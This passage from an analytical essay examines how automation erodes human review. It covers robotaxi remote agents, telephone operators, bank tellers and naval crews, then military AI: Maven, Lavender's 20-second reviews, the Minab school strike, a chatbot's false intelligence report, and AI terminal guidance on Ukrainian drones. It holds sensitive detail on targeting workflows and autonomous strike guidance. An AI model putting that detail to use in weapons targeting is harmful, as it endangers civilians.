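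Each week, Waymo's agents are on duty for a total of 11,760 hours and its cars provide about 400,000 rides. That averages less than two minutes of agent time per ride, including rides that need no help, whereas a taxi driver works for the whole ride.

The agents also have much less authority than a driver. They don't watch the cars continuously and take no part in ordinary driving. A car's software sends them a request for information when it is uncertain, and it may reject their answer. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

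*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies the senator asked refused to say how often their remote staff step in. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how long an agent has for each request. The companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

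Some of the remote workers used to ride in the cars as safety operators. Wong interviewed one, a former driving instructor who joined Pony.ai in 2021, when a car might need five or six takeovers a day. The operator moved to a desk after the company began testing cars with no one inside. Pony.ai's cars now get past parked vehicles and street-cleaning trucks by themselves, and its remote staff spend more of their time dealing with seat belts, lost earphones and frightened passengers.

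*Shifting, Not Shrinking* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023) describes the taxi operator's role as transformed, not eliminated, but the number of jobs can still fall as the work changes. *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) compares the costs of traditional taxi and robotaxi services. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the 2024 models imply a loss of 57 to 76 percent of frontline jobs if robotaxis replace taxis. The estimate depends on how many cars each worker is assumed to support, and it is not a count of jobs already lost.

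### Tasks, demand and new work

For the number of jobs to stay the same, people would have to take 2.3 times as many rides after a 57 percent cut in the work per ride, and 4.2 times as many after a 76 percent cut. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo address questions like whether demand can grow that much.

Their model treats production as a range of tasks, not as a set of jobs. Imagine the tasks on a line from N − 1 to N, ordered so that people have the greatest advantage over machines at the upper end. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do those above it. In the simplest version, where each task receives an equal share of spending, total wages are

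**wages = (N − I) × Y**

where Y is the value of everything produced. Automation moves I upwards, so people do fewer tasks. It also lowers costs, which raises Y and with it the demand for the remaining human tasks. New tasks that suit people raise N, and the oldest tasks drop out at the other end.

Suppose people do 60 percent of the tasks and automation reduces this to 50 percent. Total wages fall unless output grows by at least 20 percent. If new tasks bring the human share back to 55 percent, growth of about 9 percent is enough.

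In the model, a machine only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces adds little to output, so it takes over the task without creating much demand for other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. It follows that an excellent machine can be better for employment than a mediocre one, which is not part of the five-step argument.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced the demand for labour in the United States by about 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, the loss was about 0.70 percent a year and the gain only 0.35 percent. They inferred these figures from changes in labour's share of income in each industry and did not observe the tasks themselves, so anything else that changed the share could distort the estimates. Their model covers jobs and wages but not whether workers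 can stop the machines.

#### Telephone operators and bank tellers

Early telephone operators connected every call by hand. As a city's network grew, each operator had more lines to handle, and a call between exchanges could need two operators. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began installing automatic switches on a large scale around 1920. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities before and after the change. Operators who lost their jobs were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to have lower-paid jobs. Younger women who would once have become operators found other jobs, such as secretarial and restaurant work.

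The United States still had about 350,000 telephone operators around 1950, because people made many more calls, long-distance calls needed an operator, and offices had their own switchboards. Customers then began to dial long-distance calls themselves, and offices automated their switchboards. Only a few thousand operators were left by the early 2020s.

Bank tellers are the usual counterexample. American banks began to install cash machines around 1970, but the number of tellers grew for decades, from about 500,000 in 1980 to a peak of about 600,000 in the late 2000s. The economist James Bessen attributed this growth to the lower cost of running a branch. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, but the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent.

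Together, those two figures imply a 7 percent fall in urban tellers, since 13/20 times 1.43 is 0.93. Cheaper branches made up for most of the loss, but something else must account for the rest of the national trend. The cash machine was only partly responsible for the extra branches, because changes in the law also encouraged banks to open them, especially after 1994, when Congress made it easier for banks to operate across state lines.

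The number of tellers later fell, to roughly 350,000 by 2023, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected it to keep falling. Cash machines had taken over some of the work of a bank visit, but phones made the visit itself unnecessary for many customers. Telephone operators went through the same change when callers could dial any number themselves. More demand can keep people employed only while each call or visit still needs some human work.

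### What made a cut last

Lasting cuts usually came after a machine had taken over someone's whole task, as with the navigator and most telephone operators. The Navy instead cut crews because it expected work to disappear, but much of it remained, since sailors still had to clean and repair the ship, stand watch and be ready to fight fires. The Zumwalt's crew size, which the Navy planned together with the ship, has held up better than the cuts it made on ships designed for larger crews.

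Outside regulation also affected how quickly crews were cut. An airline could not drop the flight engineer until a regulator had accepted the aircraft with a crew of two, and EASA has so far refused to accept one pilot without evidence of equal safety. The Navy set its own requirements, so it could cut crews before proving that smaller ones were adequate. The cuts promptly saved money on personnel but later led to repairs and tired sailors. An outside regulator might well have prevented some of the cuts that the Navy later reversed.

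The fall in crew numbers gives the five-step argument less support than it appears to. Airlines and the Navy wanted to save on wages, and there is little sign that they thought flight engineers or sailors were too slow. The Navy also began adding sailors back in 2010 and raised its crew requirements again in 2019 despite continued pressure on its budget, which counts against step four.

Waymo is a clearer case of delay. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of the company's cars stopped in the road. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo said afterwards that a rush of these requests had created a backlog and contributed to congestion. At 43 cars per agent, if every car sends a request at once and each answer takes one minute, the last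 car waits 43 minutes. Waymo could have kept more agents on call for such days, but the remedy it announced was a software update to let the cars proceed more decisively in a power cut.

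## 2017 to 2026: AI that proposes military targets

Since 2017 armed forces have used AI decision-support systems to find and propose targets, with a human in the loop to approve each attack. A ship's crew using air defences must act before an incoming missile hits, whereas an army working through a list of buildings mostly sets its own pace. The enemy's speed is therefore rarely why its reviewers get only seconds for each target.

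### From sensor data to an approved strike

In an invented example, a drone films a truck that carries a missile launcher. A vision program trained on labelled images marks the truck and estimates how likely it is to be a launcher. Other software matches the truck's position with radar, intercepted radio signals and written reports, and puts everything on one map. An analyst who finds the match convincing nominates the truck as a target. The software can then rank it against other targets and suggest which aircraft or missile should hit it.

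People can stop the process at several points. In US practice, analysts vet a nominated target by checking whether the intelligence about it is accurate. Others validate it by deciding whether an attack would be lawful and would serve the campaign. Planners check it against a list of places forces must not strike, such as schools and hospitals, and estimate how many civilians the weapon might kill. Finally, a commander approves the strike. The process can take weeks for a building and minutes for a truck about to drive away.

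"Human in the loop" usually refers to the commander's approval, but that approval is only as reliable as the vetting before it. A commander who sees a symbol marked "naval base" can ask whether the base is worth a missile, but can't tell from the symbol that part of the base is now used for something else. An army can therefore remove most of the human work from targeting without changing the final approval step.

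### Project Maven

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. The first programs picked out objects such as vehicles in the footage. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after protests about its involvement, and the software company Palantir replaced it, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war.

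Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from drones, satellites, radar and text on one display, and it later gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the system identified top-priority targets in the 2026 war and helped choose the weapons. The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" that March, a status meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary critical of the decision, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. An organisation that uses one system for nearly every strike would find it hard to return to working without it, as step four of the argument predicts.

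Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that one targeting officer could sign off about 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or about 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg, and later cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

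At those rates, an officer who accepted every identification would approve about 25 correct and five wrong ones an hour working by hand, and 48 correct and 32 wrong ones with Maven. Correct identifications would nearly double, but errors would rise more than sixfold. Officers presumably reject many of the wrong ones, and the software has had years to improve, so these figures don't estimate what happened in Iran. Still, counting targets per hour can make a worse process look better, because the count includes the wrong ones.

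The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study by Emelia Probasco for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Probasco followed the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested Maven in a series of exercises. A targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven reportedly matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

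This comparison measures how many people a targeting cell needs to process a given flow of targets. It leaves out the people elsewhere who build and update the intelligence databases, label training images or maintain the software, much as a count of Predator pilots leaves out most of the Predator's staff. It also compares exercises with a war, and it does not measure how many mistakes either group made. Little was lost if the other 1,980 people mainly copied coordinates from one screen to another, but if some of them knew the places on the list, the smaller cell has lost people who could correct mistakes, and the comparison would not show that loss.

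The corps also aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to pursue or reject a target. If twenty people split the work, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each decision.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A vision program can also create decisions that people would not otherwise have faced. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, the three men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had little time to determine whether its passengers were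 fighters.

To look for a wider effect, Airwars compared the alleged US strikes it had recorded in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after US forces began using Maven there. Manson's book on the project dates that start to December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, and the last row of the table is derived from them.

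| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 are therefore explained by the number of strikes and 19 by the higher rate. The rate itself is uncertain. The difference between one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) and one in five of 153 (about 31) could easily arise by chance even if the risk per strike had not changed.

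Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed an earlier rule that commanders be nearly certain they would not harm civilians. This change alone could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the investigation published jointly by The Intercept and Airwars, says that other factors contributed. It also says that the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used AI that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible".

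Adjusting for the number of strikes doesn't fully solve the problem, because Maven may have helped to raise that number. If software finds more vehicles, commanders have more to attack, and the extra strikes result partly from the software. A better test, which only the Pentagon could run, would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules.

The Airwars data are good evidence that Maven did not make US strikes in Somalia visibly safer for civilians, but weak evidence that it made the strikes more dangerous.

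### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of a system called Lavender. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender used surveillance data, such as phone use and contacts, to score almost every adult in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, it reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

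According to the officers, the army checked a few hundred of the names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. After that, they said, the army let officers use its lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding only a stamp of approval. Keating (2026) cites the case in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* as an example of people formally making a decision that a machine had already made.

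At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 17 shifts of 12 hours. At 20 minutes each, the review would take more than 1,000 such shifts. A large army could have staffed that many shifts, so the short review was a choice about where to assign people. The army also had no fixed deadline, as it would with an incoming missile. Many of the suspects were at home, and the officers said the army often preferred to attack them there because they were easier to find.

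The reviewers reportedly checked mainly that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. A man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass that check, so more time would not have helped much. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, but that rate comes from a small sample and depends on how the army defined a militant. The rate would rise if commanders lowered the score needed to count as a target, as the officers said they did when they wanted more names.

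The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it had no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it complies with international law and the military's directives.

The dispute is partly about words, since a database that combines sources and ranks people could fit both descriptions. The disagreement about independent examination is more important. Both sides could be accurate if the directives required a proper check but officers under pressure to produce targets didn't carry one out. Logs of how long each file stayed open and how often a reviewer removed a name would settle this, but outsiders have not seen them. The 20-second figure therefore remains an allegation by several people who say they did the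 work.

### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. The US military was aiming at a Revolutionary Guard navy base on the same block.

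The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Outsiders know about the cause only from satellite images, which anyone can check, and from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own offices.

The images show that the school was once part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and an image from December 2025 showed what appeared to be people playing in the yard. US databases still listed the school as military, and it was on the US target list.

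According to a Los Angeles Times investigation reported by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019 but entered them in a system that was not connected to the main target database. The main database therefore still listed the school as a naval facility seven years later.

The databases did display warnings that their information was out of date. In July, Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders had bypassed these warnings. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. CNN's sources also said that nobody updated this record because the Pentagon's leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the ones that seemed most threatening, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left many lower-priority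 sites for later. 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, relayed that part of the account for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

In September 2026, Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the software's role, citing officials involved in the unreleased inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account in a partisan newsletter. The headline is stronger than the text, which describes three failures: outdated intelligence, a reduced civilian-protection staff, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure.

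By this account, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. US Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Some of the command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for the school.

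Reports differ on the size of the staff cut. In March a US official told the broadcaster PBS that the cuts had removed two-thirds of the staff at the Middle East command and 90 percent at the Pentagon's own office, according to a transcript from WHYY. Cutting a team of ten by two-thirds would leave three or four people. The officials may have counted at different times or included different jobs, but they agree that the team had lost most of its members before the war.

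Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and, in the company's words, "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed".

Palantir's reply and the later change are compatible, because a program that was never meant to check the age of a record has not malfunctioned when it does not. But if staff believed that Maven checked the age, they had a reason to check less themselves, and the record then went through without a proper check by either. Anyone could have found out before the war that Maven did not check the age of records, by asking Palantir or testing it with a few outdated ones.

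### A thousand targets in a day

Nobody outside the military knows how many people reviewed the targets for the first day. As an illustration, assume 20 reviewers, about the size of the cell in the CSET comparison, each working a 12-hour shift. Together they have 14,400 minutes. For 1,000 targets, that gives

**(20 × 720 minutes) ÷ 1,000 targets = 14.4 minutes per target**

Fourteen minutes might be enough to compare a record with a recent satellite image, if the image is at hand and the reviewer does nothing else. It is probably not enough to call another agency and resolve a doubt. With 2,000 people, as in 2003, there would be 24 hours of staff time for each target.

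An important weakness of the example is that planners can prepare fixed targets long before a war. The same 20 people would have had more than seven hours for each target if they had spread the work over 30 days. But early preparation is also risky, because planners may choose a target years ahead and not review it again until someone considers a strike (Lowell, *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, The Guardian). In 2013, a careful analyst would have correctly described the Minab site as part of a base. The site needed another review shortly before the attack, and a sudden demand for 1,000 targets leaves less time for such reviews.

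The pace later fell. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 targets after a month. If 1,000 of those came on the first day, the other 12,000 averaged about 414 a day, and the assumed reviewers would have had nearly 35 minutes for each.

The same formula shows how the staff cut could affect the time available to review each target. With 1,000 targets and a 12-hour shift, ten civilian-harm specialists would have a little over seven minutes per target, while one would have 43 seconds. Specialists wouldn't look at every target, since many are far from any civilians. If they looked only at the riskiest tenth, ten people would have 72 minutes per target and one person would have about seven.

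### Software, tempo and staffing

Several of the reported failures at Minab would have been possible without AI, and some began long before the war.

| Reported failure | When it arose | Main source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Database still listed the school as military | From about 2016 | Record-keeping |
| Analyst's correction did not reach the main database | 2019 | Unconnected software |
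| Most civilian-harm staff gone | Before the war | Political decision |
| Lower-priority records not updated | Just before the war | Tempo |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Just before the war | Tempo and command decisions |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | During target preparation | Reliance on software |

Outdated data can also lead to deadly strikes when targeting is much slower. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. By the US government's account, intelligence officers were looking for an arms agency, marked the wrong location on a map, and checked the site against databases that still listed the embassy at its former address. They had weeks to check and did not use AI. The Minab error is the same kind of mistake, which shows that such mistakes can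 happen without the software.

Maven probably made the pace of the strikes possible. Without software that assembles target lists in minutes, the US military would have needed many more people to strike 1,000 targets in a day, or it would have struck fewer. With fewer targets, analysts might have reviewed the Minab record in time, or commanders might have dropped the site as a low priority. That is a causal role even if every function of the program worked as designed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. That would make the software's role more direct, but a recommendation drawn from the old database would repeat the old mistake.

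The software allowed 1,000 strikes in a day, but the US and Israeli governments chose the date, and US commanders chose the scale. Their military reason for a large opening attack was to hit leaders, aircraft and launchers before Iran could hide them. This reason is weaker for buildings. The naval base would still have been there a week later, though its personnel and equipment might not have been. Delaying strikes on the fixed sites whose records carried warnings would have sacrificed some surprise but kept most of the campaign's speed.

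Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. This fits Winner's idea of reverse adaptation well. Nobody can count progress towards the end of a war as they can count Maven's targets. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

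Separately, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon dismantled most of its units working on civilian harm. The reports do not suggest that it cut them because Maven had taken over their work, so the cut gives little direct support to the claim that efficient machines push people out. It does fit the broader complaint that people in a hurry see human checks as delay. In a January speech on military AI, Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

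The causes also multiplied each other's effects, so it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the blame. With a tenth as many reviewers and ten times as many targets, each target gets a hundredth of the review time. The reviewers might have coped if either their team had been larger or the list of targets had been shorter.

It is also unclear whether a warning from Maven would have saved the school, because commanders had already bypassed the warnings in the databases. A general warning that a record is old has less effect when hundreds of records carry it. A specific warning, such as "this building has had a playground since 2018", would be much harder to ignore. If Palantir's new functions can produce such warnings, they may do more good than another hurried reviewer, because a program can compare 1,000 records with recent images in the time available. The functions could also give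 staff more reason to stop checking for themselves. Ghanem's test, which plants known faults, could measure both effects.

Lawyers and campaigners have pointed to the duty under the laws of war to do everything feasible to verify a target, which Human Rights Watch (2026) invoked after the Minab strike. In September, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI has prepared (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. If so, having a human in the loop did not prevent the strike.

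The military has also been slow to learn from the case. Analysts normally conduct a full intelligence review after a notable strike, but Cohen reported that nobody had ordered one by early July. One US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Central Command received the investigation's findings in April but let only a handful of officers see details from the interviews. CNN's sources thought this material could help commanders who were still launching strikes. Wiener's manufacturer kept making bottles because the news came too late, whereas here the military had some of the news but withheld it from the people who could use it.

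### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, a US intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials re-examined the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

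Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays how an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard official intelligence report, and circulated it.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A rough note saying that a chatbot thought the cargo looked suspicious would have invited questions, but the standard format made the same guess look like the considered judgement of an intelligence service. Officers who receive hundreds of such documents take the format as a sign that somebody has checked the contents, but a language model can now produce a document in that format in seconds without anyone checking it.

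Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, which experiments have measured since the 1990s. That may be right, but the public account doesn't establish it, because nobody has reported what evidence the analyst had against the chatbot's answer or whether the analyst looked for any. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question their data, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

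The story relies on CNN's sources, and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The account of how close the two countries came to fighting is one source's opinion. A boarding party might have found harmless cargo, apologized and left.

The human check worked in this case, but only just in time. Officials had one ship to consider, and a mistake could have led to a conflict with China, so they had both the time and a strong reason to look again. The record for the Minab site was a low priority among more than a thousand. Extra scrutiny of the most alarming decisions is sensible, but it leaves routine ones with only the remaining review time. If the report on the ship had noted that a chatbot identified the cargo, officials might have asked the same questions before any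 aircraft took off.

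## 2022 to 2026: drones that complete an attack without a pilot

In the war in Ukraine, the pilot of a small attack drone often loses the video feed in the last seconds before impact. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both armies have worked around this by either letting software fly the end of the attack or connecting the drone to its pilot by cable.

Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot wears video goggles, steers a small quadcopter carrying an explosive charge and usually crashes it into the target. In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year.

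### Why the pilot loses the drone

The radio link tends to fail near the target, where the pilot needs it most. As the drone descends, hills and buildings block the signal. Many valuable targets also have portable jammers, which drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both problems, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. A drone flying at 25 metres a second would cross 250 metres of jamming in ten seconds, so software has to replace the pilot for only about that long.

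Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025 and kept statistics on its flights. He reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that enemy jamming brought down the drone on 31 percent of flights. Another 3 percent failed because Ukrainian forces had switched on their own jammers without warning. When pilots expected to lose the signal near the ground, they sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that momentum would carry it there. Software that takes over when the signal drops guides a drone that the pilot can no longer control.

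Signal delay was another reason for automation, besides jamming. CSIS describes delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. A pilot steering by a picture that old is too slow, as one would expect from the five-step argument.

Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia, and its officers told CSIS that they wanted to take people out of direct combat. Doing so need not reduce human authority over the weapons. In December 2024, for example, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people steered from a distance.

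### Who searches, identifies, chooses and steers

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a camera and small computer for FPV drones for about $50 to $100. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target and flips a switch. The software then draws a red square around the target and takes over. One algorithm tracks the target while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline as it moves. A rival system, VGI-9, still lets the pilot make small corrections while the link lasts, for instance to aim at the thinnest armour on a tank.

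| Type of drone | Searches | Identifies | Chooses the target | Steers the last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio or fibre-optic FPV | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot or commander | Pilot |
| FPV with final guidance | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot or commander | Software |
| FPV with final guidance and target recognition | Pilot and software | Software suggests, pilot confirms | Pilot or commander | Software |
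| Fully autonomous attack drone | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Final guidance automates only the steering. A drone with no other automation is not an autonomous weapon under the US definition, because a person selected the target. Homing missiles have worked in much the same way for decades, though they cost far more. If the link fails after lock-on, the pilot cannot call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the truck. A pilot flying without automation could not steer away after losing the link either.

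Target recognition takes over more of the pilot's judgement. CSIS reports that it works at about one kilometre on average in combat, and up to two kilometres in good conditions. In October 2026 Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, quoted a soldier who said that the AI could mark a target with a square from a kilometre away, when the pilot might not see it. A pilot who approves the marked target still chooses what to attack, but has to trust the software to identify it correctly. A separate reconnaissance drone could provide an independent check, and Jajcay's team usually had a navigator who could watch video from one.

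Evidence of drones that carry out a whole attack without a pilot is less clear. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) states that nobody has fielded such a drone and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. The paper may use "autonomous" more loosely in the second statement, but it does not explain the difference.

Makers also use "autonomous" loosely. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers said their Tyuvik drone struck autonomously after an operator had picked the target, which describes final guidance. In March 2026, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* found that AI in Ukraine still worked mainly with a human in the loop. Six months later, the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that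 AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

Some long-range drones instead fly parts of the route by themselves and leave the final approach mostly to a person. The Ukrainian Lyutyi, which has attacked oil refineries deep inside Russia, worked this way when CSIS studied it. One operator described receiving a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages from analysts he had never met.

### Do the guided drones hit more often?

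CSIS reports that final guidance raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Several people from different military units and companies agreed on these figures, but the figures did not come from a controlled trial. Other estimates of the success rate with manual flying vary widely.

| Drone and pilot | Success rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, most missions | 10–15% | CSIS interviews |
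| Manual, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | CSIS interviews |
| Manual, most successful pilots | 70–80% | Interview that Isegoria quotes |
| Manual, Jajcay's team | 43% of flights | Team member's own count |
| With final guidance | 70–80% | CSIS interviews |

The interview in Isegoria's *It really depends on how skillful the pilot is* suggests that the best pilots can match the software by hand, so part of the claimed improvement may depend on who was flying before. Jajcay's figure also depends on which missions are counted, falling from 43 percent to between 20 and 30 percent if it includes those the team declined because of weather, faults or interference.

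Jajcay's count also allows a rough check of the claim. If the 31 percent of flights that met enemy jamming had instead succeeded as often as the rest, the team's success rate would have been 43 ÷ 69, or 62 percent. Final guidance can also correct a pilot's steering errors, so 70 percent is plausible for drones that get off the ground. But that would be only about 1.6 times the team's actual rate, well short of the three or four times that CSIS reports.

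Operators told CSIS that the software usually got a drone within a "reasonable" distance of its aim point, so a hit might disable a tank without destroying it. Manufacturers said VGI-9 could strike targets moving at up to 80 km/h, but a soldier whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and performed badly against vehicles on uneven ground. The soldier may have used a different or older system.

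Even a moderate improvement in the hit rate can pay for itself. Jajcay put the materials cost of a flight at about $500, so at a 15 percent success rate each hit costs about $3,300. A $100 module that raises the rate to 75 percent cuts this to $800. The saving is smaller for Jajcay's team, which achieved 43 percent by hand, or about $1,160 per hit. A pilot who already hits 75 percent of the time would gain from the module only where the link fails.

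The module also reduces the need for skilled pilots. A basic Ukrainian FPV course takes about five weeks, and proficiency can take months, whereas CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the automated functions in less than a day. An army that trains many pilots this way will probably have fewer who can hit a target by hand when the software fails. Bainbridge predicted this kind of deskilling, though no one seems to have measured it in this case.

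### How widely armies use them

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the first CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. No public count seems to show whether Ukraine reached that goal.

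Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI-guided FPV drones to 2025. In spring 2026, fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began relentlessly striking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front.

Official strike figures suggest that the 2025 results fell short of the most optimistic claims. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted 819,737 successful FPV and bomber strikes that year, all confirmed on video. If half of the 4.5 million FPV drones had carried final guidance and 75 percent of those had hit, they alone would have made about 1.7 million strikes. Jajcay found that faults stopped a quarter of drones from taking off, which would reduce the total to almost 1.3 million. Other drones may have gone into storage or hit targets without leaving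 usable video. Even so, Ukraine probably did not achieve both the 50 percent share and the 75 percent success rate in 2025.

### A cable that keeps the pilot in control

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so there is no radio link to jam. The drone can also fly behind a hill or wait beside a road for hours until a vehicle passes.

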